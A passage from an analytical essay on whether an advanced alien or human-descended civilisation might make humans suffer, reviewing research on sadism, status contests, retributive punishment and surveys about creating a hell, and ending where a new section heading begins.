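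The journal published Nell's article with replies from other researchers, several of whom doubted the link with hunting. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt replied that there is no evidence that predators enjoy their prey's pain. Nell had relied on the release of dopamine in the brain during predation, but Behrendt pointed out that dopamine drives an animal to pursue something and is not the experience of reward itself. A human hunter's pleasure could come from solving a difficult problem or from being admired. In *Cruelty may be a self-control device against sympathy*, Ainslie (2006) likewise distinguished the euphoria of hunting or battle from savouring a victim's suffering. In *Human cruelty is rooted in the reinforcing effects of intraspecific aggression*, Potegal (2006) argued that fights for dominance within a species have far deeper roots than predation and are the more likely source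 of cruelty.

The physiologist Mary Dallman thought Nell was probably right about predation, but she also described baboons that had just lost a fight to a dominant male. Those that then attacked a weaker baboon had lower levels of a stress hormone than those that did not. Such relief could make cruelty to the weak rewarding even in a species that had never hunted. Another reply objected that large-scale atrocities depend heavily on ideology and training, which teach people who are kind elsewhere to switch off their moral restraint. This explains how ordinary people come to take part in atrocities better than it explains why anyone enjoys them.

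The migraine experiment also counts somewhat against Nell's explanation. If the reward came from blood and cries, a verbal report of a headache should have had little effect, but sadistic participants' responses depended on it. Explanations based on punishment or dominance fit better, because for both it matters whether the victim was really hurt.

### When harming others at a cost can spread

Biologists use the word "spite" more widely than this discussion has, for any act that leaves both the actor and the victim with fewer surviving offspring, whatever the actor wanted. It seems impossible that natural selection could favour such an act, but the biologist William Hamilton worked out when it can. Let c be the number of offspring the actor loses, d the number the victim loses, and r how closely the two are related compared with the average for the population. A victim who shares fewer genes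 with the actor than an average member does has a negative r. Spite can spread when

−r·d > c.

Since c and d are both positive, this is possible only if r is negative.

In a small population this can happen even if the actor picks victims at random. Suppose N individuals, none of them close relatives, compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation. The actor is part of the population and is perfectly related to itself, so everyone else must be slightly less related to it than average. Their relatedness to the actor is r = −1/(N − 1), so the condition becomes d > (N − 1)c.

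In a hypothetical group of five, r is −1/4. If the actor loses one offspring and the victim loses six, the act will spread, because the four others lose an average of 1.5 each and the actor loses only one. In a population of 1,001, the victim would have to lose more than a thousand for the act to spread.

Spite can also evolve in larger populations if harming non-relatives benefits the actor's relatives. But *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* calls examples extraordinarily rare, partly because harming others is seldom the best way to help one's family. It is also hard to rule out that the actor gains something later. Spiteful acts are still surprisingly common in humans, probably more because of such later gains, or motives that once brought them, than because of Hamilton's condition.

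None of this gives an alien species a reason to evolve spite towards humans in particular. Spite can evolve in a small group because the victim's loss increases everyone else's share of the next generation, but humans would not be competing for places in an alien species' next generation. Any spite aliens felt towards us would have to be left over from competition among themselves.

### What other animals do

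Punishment is common among animals. *Human and nonhuman norms* lists fish that punish smaller cleaner fish for eating their mucus instead of their parasites, and cowbirds that destroy the nests of birds that have thrown out cowbird eggs. Retaliation in such distantly related species suggests that it evolves readily, but it doesn't show that any of these animals wants the offender to suffer.

Jensen, Call and Tomasello tested this in chimpanzees in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful* (2007). A chimpanzee could pull a rope to collapse a table and put the food on it out of another's reach. Chimpanzees did this much more often when the other had stolen the food from them than when a human experimenter had moved it to the other's side. Theft angered them more than another animal's good fortune did. In laboratory studies, chimpanzees have also failed to punish a thief who robbed another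 chimpanzee. They sometimes refuse to take part in a task when a partner gets a better reward, which falls short of attacking the partner, but *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* cites it as a reason not to distinguish too sharply between apes and humans.

Other cases are harder to interpret. CARTA mentions orcas that repeatedly bat small live seals into the air and leave them uneaten, and primates that bite rivals where it hurts most. The orcas could be practising hunting, and the primates could be discouraging future fights. Buhler thinks sadism would not be surprising in some intelligent mammals but would be very hard to prove. No experiment has yet shown a non-human animal choosing another's suffering for its own sake.

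Chimpanzees hunt, fight over rank, retaliate and kill members of neighbouring groups. If these behaviours were enough to produce sadism, chimpanzees should show it clearly. Humans have much the same history but are far better at working out what others feel. Sadism may require that ability too, because no creature can want suffering as such without some idea of what suffering is.

### What other intelligent species would probably share

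A technological species almost certainly has to cooperate, since building something like a spacecraft takes many individuals. Wherever individuals cooperate, some can cheat, so the conditions for punishment are likely to exist. Contests for rank are also likely if individuals live together and compete for mates or food. Members would need to understand one another's minds fairly well to cooperate and teach on the scale that technology requires. Most evolved civilisations would therefore probably have had the preconditions for sadism.

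It is less certain that a technological species would have descended from hunters. Its ancestors might have grazed, filtered food from water or eaten something with no nervous system. Such a species would be much less prone to cruelty if Nell is right, though his critics' view implies that diet would matter little.

Whether a species evolves sadism could depend on how it reproduces. If its groups consisted of near-identical relatives, harming a neighbour would be almost as bad for an individual's genes as harming itself, so there would be little struggle for dominance within the group. That restraint might not extend to strangers from other groups. Sadism could then evolve because it helped to intimidate enemies, even if rivalry within the group did not produce it.

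Even where all the conditions for sadism are met, natural selection can solve the same problems in other ways. A creature could punish a thief until he gave back the food, or drive a rival away and feel satisfied once he had gone, without caring how either felt. Such motives would be enough if they reliably produced the behaviour. Humans seem to have a mixture, in which most people feel some satisfaction when an enemy suffers and a minority enjoy the suffering of people who have done nothing to them. Nobody knows whether evolution would often produce this mixture or whether it is peculiar to humans. The conditions look common enough that some sadism elsewhere would not be surprising, but the animal evidence gives no reason to think it inevitable.

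### From rivals to a powerless species

If the members of a far more advanced civilisation had evolved to enjoy the suffering of rivals, they might feel nothing in particular about ours, because we would be neither their rivals nor their enemies. But evolved desires often outlast the circumstances that made them useful. People crave sugar when they are in no danger of starving, and the sadists in Chester's study attacked innocent strangers from whom they had nothing to gain. Those in Buckels's study became harsher when they found that their opponent was harmless. A victim's weakness does not deter people like these and may attract them. Satisfaction at the pain of someone who has cheated or threatened you is more common, but it would not extend to humans unless the civilisation thought we had done something similar.

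Its members would also have to recognise that we were suffering. This should be easy, because a civilisation able to reach Earth could study human nerves and behaviour, or learn a human language and ask. But they might not respond emotionally to what they learned. Human sympathy and cruelty both seem to depend partly on familiar signs, such as a scream or a frightened face. People notice distress in a dog much more readily than in a fish. Aliens might respond to a particular smell or a change of skin colour, and a crying human might have little effect on them.

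In the bug experiment, some students with high sadism scores preferred killing pill bugs, which are crustaceans only distantly related to humans, to cleaning toilets. But Buckels and colleagues had given the bugs endearing names and designed the killing machine to make a crunching sound, so that the victims would seem more like people and the killing more gruesome. Without the names and the crunching, the students might have seen the task as pest control. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* found that sadists are also drawn to these games. The characters in them show signs of pain but feel none, so for some sadists the signs may matter more than real suffering.

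The migraine experiment suggests otherwise, because participants needed only the experimenters' word that the victim had a headache. An alien who responded in the same way could enjoy human suffering after reading a report about it. But the victims were fellow humans, whose headaches the participants could easily imagine. Nobody has shown that a sadist would get the same pleasure from being told that a creature with a completely different kind of body was in a state equivalent to pain.

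There is a little evidence that a member of one species can want to see a member of another hurt. Some children who are cruel to people begin with animals, and *Human and nonhuman norms* cites a study in which captive chimpanzees went to some trouble to watch the punishment of a human who had treated them badly. But those victims were fellow mammals with similar faces and voices, and the chimpanzees had grown up around humans and had a grievance.

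Being so unlike us may make aliens more willing to harm humans for practical reasons, with little effect on sadism. In two experiments that Lobbestael and colleagues describe, people who felt more similar to bugs killed fewer of them, and people whom the researchers had led to dislike bugs killed more. The dislike did not increase how much they enjoyed the killing, though. Being foreign or disliked may therefore remove a victim's protection without making the victim's pain more attractive.

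Statman (2022), in *Cruelty, Sadism, and the Joy of Inflicting Pain for its Own Sake*, argues that people can be cruel without properly understanding their victims' moral standing. An alien could therefore think that human lives counted for nothing and still enjoy watching us suffer. On Ainslie's theory, by contrast, cruelty may help people control their own sympathy, so aliens who felt no sympathy for humans would not need cruelty for that purpose.

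An alien sadist might have little interest in humans. If its desire was adapted to its own species, it would want victims whose suffering it could recognise, and its own kind would suit it better. Humans would be in more danger from a sadist who cared about suffering wherever it occurred, or who wanted variety. Lobbestael and colleagues cite experiments in which boredom made people more likely to grind up worms or destroy strangers' earnings, but only if they already scored high on sadism. Very long-lived beings with few demands on their time might often be bored, although we have no idea whether they would feel boredom at all.

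Most of these obstacles disappear if the advanced civilisation consists of our descendants, who might still recognise a human cry without having to learn what it meant. The same is true of anyone who simulated humans because they were, or had once been, human themselves.

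## Could its members hurt us to raise their standing among themselves?

A member of an advanced civilisation who wanted to impress the others might hurt humans without caring what the humans felt. Whether this raised the member's standing would depend on what the others feared or admired.

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Henrich and Gil-White separate dominance, which rests on force or threats, from prestige, which they trace to learning. People who could identify and copy the most successful hunter, for example, did better than people who copied others at random. Copying works best up close, so learners evolved a tendency to flatter and defer to those they wanted to learn from. Newcomers could then save effort by looking for whoever already received the most deference.

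In *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015) reviewed the evidence that people want status for its own sake. People's well-being, self-esteem and health seem to depend on how much others respect them. They watch their standing closely and react strongly to threats to it, whatever their culture, age or personality. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the motive is fundamental, although several well-known lists of basic human motives leave it out. But by status they mean respect, admiration and voluntary deference. They excluded studies of dominance, and remarked that few scholars, if any, think humans have a basic need to gain influence through fear. So this is evidence that people want to be admired, which leads to cruelty only where people admire cruelty.

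Researchers disagree about how much fear contributes to rank. Durkee and colleagues found that people in 14 nations gave status more for the benefits someone could provide than for the harm they could do. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich (2021), in *Dominance is necessary to explain human status hierarchies*, objected that the study's measures overlapped too much to separate the two. Durkee and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Status foundations* to address the overlap and reached the same conclusion. Even if they are right, fear could still contribute to rank.

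### How cruelty can buy rank

Violence can show strength. Among the Maasai of eastern Africa, killing a lion is a ritual of manhood, and the first hunter to spear it gains prestige. Violence can also show that someone has no need to fear revenge. A ruler who tortured prisoners in public showed the prisoners' friends that he was not afraid of them. Buhler says this practice was common in ancient Rome and medieval Europe.

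Hunters may also kill to show that they have resources to waste. In *Why men trophy hunt*, Darimont, Codding and Hawkes (2017) describe turtle hunting among the Meriam people of Australia. Men, women and children all collect green turtles that come ashore to lay eggs, but only men hunt them at sea. This is expensive and dangerous, and other people eat most of the meat. Successful turtle hunters nevertheless gain recognition, marry earlier and have more surviving children. Darimont and colleagues suggest that trophy hunters from rich countries have a similar motive. With modern weapons, a hunt seldom proves great physical ability, but it does prove that the hunter has money and time to spare. Hunting clubs award status through elaborate scoring systems, and hunters pose for photographs with the carcass.

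Mihalik, Bateman and Darimont (2019), in *Trophy hunters pay more to target larger-bodied carnivores*, tested this on the advertised prices of 721 guided hunts for 15 large North American mammals. The price of hunting a carnivore rose with its size, from about $550 to $1,800 a day, while hoofed animals cost about $900 whatever their size. Rarity and a reputation for danger or difficulty made no clear difference, although they had expected both to raise the price, so the theory has only partial support. The prices also don't suggest that hunters want the animals to suffer, and a photograph of the kill looks the same if the animal died instantly.

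Suffering can also prove loyalty. In hazing, newcomers to a student fraternity or a military unit may have to crawl through mud while somebody curses at them. *Perceived Emotional Synchrony in Collective Gatherings* describes student hazing in Belgium that lasts two to four weeks. In *The evolution of extreme cooperation via shared dysphoric experiences*, researchers surveyed 146 current and former members of American fraternities and sororities. The more they felt their initiation had defined them, the more willing they said they were to sacrifice themselves for the group (a correlation of 0.43). But hazing hurts the people who want to join. Aliens with the same custom would hurt one another, and humans would be at risk only if newcomers had to prove themselves by hurting an outsider.

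### Paying to punish the generous

People will sometimes pay to hurt those who have just done them a favour. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the same experiment run with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students in groups of four received 20 tokens each per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so each student would finish the round with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, but any one of them would always do better by giving nothing. They then saw what the others had given and could pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Groups stayed together for ten rounds, and nobody learned who had punished them.

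Students in every city punished group members who gave less than they did. In some cities they also punished members who had given as much or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. There was little of this in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham, and a great deal in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. The chance to punish raised the average contribution in Boston from 9.3 tokens to 18, but in Athens the average was 6.4 without punishment and 5.7 with it. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weak rule of law, and in countries where people more readily excused tax evasion and fare dodging.

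Herrmann and colleagues think revenge is a likely explanation in most of the cities. Students who were punished in one round punished generous members more in the next, perhaps because they guessed that those members had punished them. This effect was clear in seven cities. The researchers also mention several other explanations, one of which is a taste for dominance.

Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013), in *Homo homini lupus?*, argue that competition for status drives antisocial punishment, the punishment of more cooperative players. Someone who spends one token to take three from a rival gains two tokens on that rival. If people punish for this relative gain, antisocial punishment should become rarer as it costs more tokens. Sylwester and colleagues cite an experiment by Egas and Riedl in which 28 per cent of punishments fell on more cooperative players when one token removed three.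 The share dropped to 13 per cent when it took three tokens to remove one. Relative standing can't explain the antisocial punishment that remained, because the punisher lost more tokens than the victim.

*Why Hate the Good Guy?* describes a more direct test, in which people punished high cooperators more when they were competing to be chosen as partners. This looks like rivalry over reputation. In Herrmann's experiment, though, punishment was anonymous, so nobody could become feared or admired for it. At most, those students wanted to come out ahead of the others. When Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani had 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six games, the most common strategy was never to punish.

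Antisocial punishment targets peers who are doing well or who make the punisher look bad. Humans would not be peers of an advanced civilisation's members, but one member might still harm humans to hurt a rival who was fond of them.

### What a helpless victim can prove

Beating someone who can't fight back shows very little strength, so an advanced civilisation would need some other reason to be impressed. Costly signalling theory, which Darimont and colleagues apply to hunting, gives a way to work out what that could be. Suppose a display brings a gain in rank worth b. It costs c to a member who has the quality the audience is looking for, and k to a member who lacks it. The audience learns something from the display only if

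c < b < k,

because then only members with the quality find it worth doing. In the table, b is 10 and all the costs are invented for illustration.

| Display | Cost with the quality (c) | Cost without it (k) | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurting a human who is close at hand | 0.1 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| Carrying a human between stars, then hurting them | 6 | 15 | Wealth |
| Giving peers a lavish gift | 4 | 13 | Wealth |
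| Hurting a human to prove contempt for humans | 1 | 15 | Contempt for humans |

Anyone can put on the first display, so it distinguishes nobody. The second proves wealth only because of the journey, and a member could prove the same wealth by transporting a rock just as far. A gift may use up less of the giver's wealth, since grateful recipients return some of the favour, and poorer members still couldn't give one. A member who only wanted to look rich would therefore have no reason to choose cruelty.

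Rarity would not necessarily make humans more attractive as victims, because the owner of a rare human could impress visitors for years by keeping that person alive. Killing the human would waste more, which might appeal to a very extravagant owner, but each human could be killed only once. Darimont and colleagues warn that scarce animals can become more desirable as trophies, which makes them scarcer still. But a civilisation that could copy or simulate people would have no shortage of them.

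The last display in the table is more dangerous. A member who pitied humans would find it harder to hurt one than a member who despised them, so a faction hostile to humans could use cruelty to test who really belonged. A gift to other members could not serve as that test. The test works only if some members feel pity. In a society where nobody cared about humans, k would fall to about 0.1 and hurting one would prove nothing. Laws protecting humans could have a similar effect to pity, because only members powerful enough to ignore the law could hurt humans without risk.

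A member might also win admiration by staging a spectacle that others enjoyed. If enough of the audience were sadists, even a host who was not a sadist could gain status by supplying victims. This motive would still depend on the audience's desire for suffering.

### Would abundance make the contest worse?

A rich enough civilisation could give all its members food, shelter and machines to do their work, but it could not give them all high rank. In an experiment described in *Striving for superiority*, 226 people felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone's status was equal. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (Quispe-Torreblanca, De Neve and Brown, 2026) analysed surveys of more than 90,000 people in 109 countries. In 80 per cent of the countries, well-being was more closely linked to a person's national income rank than to the size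 of their income. If rank is what matters, making everybody richer doesn't reduce the competition for it. But the surveys can't establish that rank causes well-being, and the link was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted incomes for household size.

Althaus, who writes about fanaticism as a long-term risk, suggests that contests for status could become more common as scarcity declines. In these contests, one member can gain status only if another loses it. People who didn't need to earn a living would also have more time to compete.

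More competition need not mean more cruelty, because what earns rank is largely a matter of convention. Anderson and colleagues note that athletic ability brings status in a sports team but much less among engineers. In the experiments reported in *Giving for Glory in Social Dilemmas* (Hardy and Van Vugt, 2006), the most altruistic members of a group gained the highest status when everyone could see what they gave. How much rank matters also varies, and Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found that the link between income rank and well-being was about 80 per cent weaker in the countries with the highest civic engagement. Among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, no man has coercive authority over another and there is little wealth to fight over, but *Political influence associates with cortisol and health among egalitarian forager-farmers* reports that status still brings social benefits.

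Conventions can also change so that people condemn a cruel display. In 2015, people around the world publicly shamed an American trophy hunter for killing Cecil, a well-known lion in Zimbabwe. Darimont and colleagues predicted that the shaming would make hunters boast less about killing lions on social media, but they had not measured this effect.

But kindness that earns status is usually kindness to one's own group. The Meriam hunter who provides turtle for a feast is generous to his neighbours, but he kills the turtle to do it. A contest in generosity would help humans only if the members gave one another credit for treating humans well. If Henrich and Gil-White are right that newcomers copy whoever already receives deference, a convention of rewarding either kindness or cruelty to humans could last long after its reason was forgotten. The human evidence makes it quite likely that members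 of a rich civilisation would compete for rank, but it gives no particular reason to expect them to do so by hurting humans.

### Visitors who want humans to look up to them

An advanced civilisation might also want status among humans. In *UFOs*, the economist Robin Hanson considers how some unidentified flying objects could be alien, without claiming that any are. He imagines that life from a single source seeded both the Earth and another planet, where a civilisation arose millions of years ago. That civilisation forbids its members to expand and visibly alter the galaxy, perhaps for environmental reasons or to protect its central government's control and status. It wants humans to obey the same rule but is reluctant to kill, enslave or dominate them.

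Hanson suggests that such a civilisation would therefore try to tame humans by placing itself at the top of their status hierarchy. Low-ranking social animals tend to imitate high-ranking ones. If the visitors displayed astonishing abilities over a long period and harmed nobody, humans might come to see them as very high-ranking members of their own group, work out the visitors' rule and follow it. The visitors would stay silent because humans would probably hate some of what they had to say, but Hanson argues in *Would UFO Aliens Be Our Gods?* that humans would treat them as the "top dog" even if they never spoke.

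In this scenario, the visitors seek status only so that humans will obey them, and cruelty would defeat that purpose by making them look like hostile outsiders. The weakest part of the scenario is the way they display themselves. Hanson thinks they would appear only briefly, so that humans could not work out their technology or find their bases. But brief glimpses of lights in the sky have not impressed most people, and a large, silent ship over New York would have been far more persuasive.

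## Could it believe that we deserve to suffer?

A civilisation with no taste for cruelty and no need to impress its peers could still make humans suffer if it believed justice required it. Followers of many religions have expected gods to punish people for this reason, and some philosophers defend the same reason for punishment by human courts.

### Desert as a reason to punish

Jeremy Bentham argued in the eighteenth century that the main purpose of punishment is to prevent future crimes. On this view, punishing someone is pointless if it deters nobody and reforms nobody. Retributivists disagree. Bentham's contemporary Immanuel Kant, for example, thought courts should punish criminals in proportion to their wickedness, and never merely to achieve some other good.

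Bauer and Poama's *Does suffering suffice?* (2020) examines the work of Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who has defended retributivism more systematically than most. Moore holds that culpable wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and that this alone justifies punishing them and creates a duty to do so. Milder retributivists hold only that it is permissible to punish people who deserve it, or that nobody should be punished more than they deserve.

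Moore begins with a real case of a man convicted of rape and robbery. He then imagines that, before sentencing, an accident took away the man's aggressive desires and he inherited so much money that he no longer needed to rob. Moore also imagines that the court could pretend to punish the man without anybody ever finding out. Actually punishing him would then protect nobody. Moore expects most people to think that the court should punish him anyway, and treats their judgement as evidence that deserving punishment is enough to justify it.

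That judgement might only express hatred of the offender. Moore therefore asks readers to imagine having committed a terrible crime themselves. He thinks they would feel deep guilt and believe that they ought to suffer, which could not come from resentment of somebody else. Victor Tadros objects that people suffer from guilt because they see that they have done wrong, not because they think they deserve to suffer. Martha Nussbaum calls it "magical thinking" to suppose that suffering by itself brings about justice.

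A sadist may know that cruelty is wrong and feel ashamed of it, but someone who believes that their victims deserve to suffer thinks punishing them is right, and may think mercy is wrong. Conscience then no longer holds them back. Bentham wrote of fanaticism that "it has pressed conscience into service". A civilisation with this motive could punish humans openly, through its courts, with the support of members who hated cruelty. Its members would also see no reason to edit the belief out of their minds, though proof that the humans were innocent should stop them from punishing us.

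### Experiments on why people punish

People often cite deterrence when asked why they favour punishment, but their decisions suggest a different motive. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) ran three studies with about 1,000 Princeton students, varying details of a crime that should matter either for deterrence or for what the offender deserves. For example, deterring a crime that is hard to detect requires a heavier punishment, because criminals will otherwise take the risk. What the offender deserves should instead depend on how serious the crime was and why they did it.

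In the second study, some students read about a man who embezzled money to help underpaid factory workers, and others about a man who dumped toxic waste for profit. The average punishment was 2.9 on a seven-point scale for the embezzler and 5.0 for the dumper, or about a month in jail compared with a year. The students noticed whether the crime was hard to detect and likely to get publicity, but this had no measurable effect on the sentence. The researchers then asked 96 students to sentence the man again, once to give him what he deserved and once to deter crime. The deserved sentences averaged 3.7, almost the same as the 3.8 the students had first chosen, while the deterrent sentences averaged 4.8. In the third study, students put more resources into preventing future crimes than into catching the culprit, yet they still based their sentences on what the culprit deserved.

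These results are less decisive than they look. Bentham also wanted heavier penalties for more harmful crimes, so a preference for punishing the polluter more could come from either motive. Darley et al. had earlier found, in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (2000), that sentences rose with the seriousness of the crime but not with the chance that the offender would do it again. The exception was a man whose violence came from a brain tumour. People wanted to lock him up for safety, not as a punishment. The preference for desert also extends beyond students. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found that nationally representative samples supported deterrence-based laws in the abstract but rejected their consequences.

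People who sentence an imaginary criminal spend no money to do so, but Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, gave 111 young men real money to punish with. Each man could entrust five Swiss francs to another player, the trustee, as could a bystander. The experimenters multiplied the money, and the trustee could return up to half of it or keep it all. The man then received another five francs and could spend any of it to take twice that amount from the trustee. In some games the trustee would get a note about the punishment, while in others he would never learn of it and could not work it out from his payment.

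The punishers spent more on trustees who had kept everything than on those who had returned a fair share, even when the punishment was secret, a fairly large effect of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. They also punished more when the trustee had chosen to keep the money than when a computer had made the choice, so spite and envy can't fully explain the punishment. They punished most when the trustee would find out. On a questionnaire afterwards, they rated the importance of retributive motives at only 1.75 out of 5 on average, and their answers were unrelated to how much they had punished in secret.

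The experiment is good evidence that people will pay to make a wrongdoer worse off when doing so can't deter him. But a trustee who never learns that he has lost money doesn't suffer from the loss, so the experiment doesn't show that the punishers wanted him to suffer. In this respect their motive resembles spite, except that wrongdoing triggers it. Bauer and Poama also mention the possibility that people punish even when nobody can see them because they are so used to protecting their reputations.

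The men punished less when the trustee had cheated the bystander instead of them. This case is more relevant here, since a far more advanced civilisation would rarely be the victim of anything humans did. Krasnow et al. (2016) found that people treat the mistreatment of others as a sign of how they would be treated themselves. When they already know how someone will treat them, they base their punishment on that instead. Krasnow et al. infer that human punitiveness evolved to protect the punisher's own interests. Beings whom humans couldn't hurt would have no such interest in punishing us, although the motive might persist, as a taste for cruelty might. Crockett and colleagues suggest that observers may punish more if they feel close to the victim, so visitors who felt close to octopuses because they looked like them might punish us more for how we treat octopuses.

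Bauer and Poama tested whether suffering makes a punishment seem just. They told 881 people about a rapist who served ten years in prison, although he was no longer dangerous and his sentence would deter nobody. In different versions he was happy in prison, unhappy, or neither, and he either made amends to his victim or refused. Participants rated how far justice had been done on a scale from 0 to 10.

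| Prisoner | Refused to make amends | Made amends |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 4.93 | 6.27 |
| Neither | 5.43 | 6.49 |
| Unhappy | 5.61 | 6.72 |

Suffering made the punishment seem more just, but amends mattered about twice as much. If an alien sense of justice were similar, an apology might help humans more than suffering would, provided they could find out what they had done wrong. An apology alone might not be enough, because every prisoner in the experiment also served ten years. The results also don't refute Moore, who could accept that amends make a just punishment even better.

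The share of people who count as retributivists depends heavily on how the question is asked. When Bauer and Poama asked participants to state the main aim of punishment in their own words, only 12 per cent mentioned suffering. When participants ranked five aims, the top aim for 24 per cent was giving offenders what they deserve. But 70 per cent leaned towards the view that criminals deserve to suffer even if nobody benefits.

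### People who say they would create a hell

Most people want to punish only a fairly small group of serious wrongdoers, and not with extreme or permanent suffering. Althaus and co-authors argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that fanatics may drop both limits. They may think that anyone who disagrees with them deserves punishment, and that their enemies are beyond redemption.

To find out how common such views are, they surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries. One statement was: "If hell didn't exist, or if it stopped existing, we should create it", in order to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. To count as a consistent supporter, a person had to do three things:

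- agree with the statement, by choosing at least 5 on a seven-point scale
- choose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain
- answer that at least 1 per cent of all people deserve such pain forever.

Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. For two similar statements about creating a system of endless pain, the figures were 7 to 11 per cent in the first group and 16 to 24 per cent in the second. Most of the Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics, so religious teaching about hell can't be the whole explanation.

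These percentages cover only the 1,084 people who passed the quality checks. The researchers excluded anyone who failed either of two attention checks or admitted to answering dishonestly. They also excluded people whose answers contradicted each other, such as someone who said that 80 per cent of humanity deserved very happy lives and 60 per cent deserved endless pain. In Pakistan, only 13 per cent of the sample passed. Where so many people failed, some careless ones probably passed too, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable.

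Careless answers probably don't explain the whole result, though. The question about duration had 11 possible answers, so someone who clicked at random had about a 4 per cent chance of meeting all three conditions. A stricter sample of 748 people gave similar but slightly less retributive results.

It is harder to know whether people meant what they said. Althaus and co-authors suspect that many respondents read the question quickly and took it as a chance to express dislike of evil people. Some may have seen hell as a deterrent. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed with creating hell, but only about half of those also chose "Forever", and 10.5 per cent met all three conditions. In a survey reported by Christianity Today (2021), 62 per cent of Americans said they believed in hell, but believing in hell is very different from wanting to create it. Christianity and Islam both hold that only God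 may condemn people to it.

Support for creating hell correlated at only 0.25 with sadism, measured on a scale that did not mention whether anyone deserved to suffer, so most supporters probably don't enjoy cruelty more than other people do. Support correlated slightly more strongly with various signs of fanaticism, at 0.26 to 0.37.

People who gave these answers might be horrified if they saw such a place. However, Althaus and co-authors point out that a powerful enough AI could make carrying out such a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey. The danger is clearest for a civilisation descended from humans, which could inherit both the wish and an AI able to carry it out.

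### The charges against humanity

A retributive civilisation could easily find something to punish humans for. The meat industry kills 70 billion land animals each year, about nine for every person alive. Althaus and co-authors count 116 episodes of mass violence since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, with 266 million deaths in all. Humans have also driven many species to extinction and are heating the planet. An impartial civilisation might remove humans to stop all this without blaming anyone, but a retributive one would have to decide who was guilty.

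The guilt for war might fall on a fairly small group of leaders and willing killers, since the ten worst episodes caused 68 per cent of those deaths. Responsibility for meat is spread across billions of customers. Climate change is even harder to blame on individuals, because nobody set out to cause it and nearly everyone has contributed a little. If aliens weighed motives as the Princeton students did, they might be much more lenient towards a poor farmer who cleared a forest to feed a family than towards a company that did it to raise profits.

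An alien civilisation might also accuse us of offences that no human would recognise. Human fanatics have condemned music, divorce and most books, and an alien code might forbid burying the dead or keeping plants indoors. Moore's theory requires culpable wrongdoing, so it would not justify punishing people for breaking a rule they could not have known.

Ignorance is a weaker excuse when people know the facts but misjudge what matters. People who burned coal in 1800 had no idea that it would warm the planet. Pork eaters today can easily find out how pigs live, but may sincerely believe that it doesn't matter. Philosophers disagree about whether a sincere moral mistake is an excuse. If it is, slaveholders who sincerely approved of slavery were blameless, which is hard to accept. If it isn't, humans may be guilty of serious wrongs that nobody on Earth has noticed yet.

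Punishing the whole species would mean punishing babies. After the Second World War, the German philosopher Karl Jaspers argued that only individuals, not a whole people, can be criminally guilty, although citizens may have to pay compensation for what their state did. That is different from making them suffer because they deserve it. By this standard, a consistent retributivist could justify punishing a great many humans, but not the whole species.

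Aliens might not assign responsibility to individuals. If their own members shared memories or were near-copies of one another, they might think of a species as a single offender. Punishing a human child for a human war might then seem as normal to them as jailing a thief for what his hand did. Humans have often punished whole families and nations, even though their members have separate memories and differ from one another.

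Distance would make it hard to punish the right people. A civilisation 1,000 light-years away would now see the Earth as it was 1,000 years ago, and any punishment it sent would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. The people it had watched would be dead by then. It would have to punish their descendants, who had not committed the wrongs it saw, or somehow recreate the dead, and philosophers dispute whether a recreated murderer would be the same person. Observers close to the Earth would not have this problem, nor would anyone running our world as a simulation.

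### Can a finite wrong deserve endless punishment?

Retributivists generally hold that a punishment should be in proportion to the wrong. Let D be the total suffering that a wrong deserves, and s the amount that the punishment causes each year. The punishment should then last no longer than

T = D/s.

If D is finite, T is finite too, so endless punishment at any steady intensity will eventually be too much. Endless punishment could stay within the limit only if it became less intense over time. If the suffering halved every year, for example, the total would never exceed twice the first year's amount.

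Defenders of an eternal hell have therefore argued that D is infinite or keeps growing. Medieval theologians such as Thomas Aquinas held that a wrong against an infinitely great God is infinitely serious. This argument would not apply to an advanced civilisation, which would be finite, though a conceited one might believe it did. Other theologians have argued that the damned keep sinning and so keep earning punishment. A civilisation could apply that reasoning to prisoners who cursed their jailers. In Hindu and Buddhist tradition, by contrast, beings leave hell once they have worked off their bad karma.

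Moore's argument from guilt also challenges proportionality. He says that if he had committed one particular murder, he could not imagine suffering more than he deserved. Taken literally, this means there is no upper limit on the suffering he would deserve. But people who feel extreme guilt commonly think no punishment would be too much, and that feeling is a poor guide to how long a sentence should be.

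A proportionate punishment would eventually end, but it could still be inhumanely long. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine animals killed per person each year suffers for a month, and that a judge wants every person to suffer for as long as their share of the animals did. Each person would then suffer nine months for every year of life, or forty-five years for sixty years of life.

Human punishments also end because prisoners die and prisons cost money. In 2013, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considered how technology could remove such limits. Life extension could let someone serve a sentence of hundreds of years, and a drug might make time seem to pass more slowly. If someone could copy a criminal's mind into a computer and run it a million times faster than normal, the copy could experience a 1,000-year sentence in under nine hours. Roache later said she was exploring these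 possibilities, not recommending them. In a civilisation with such technology, only opposition from other members or the punishers' own sense of proportion would limit the sentence.

### Would understanding us weaken the blame?

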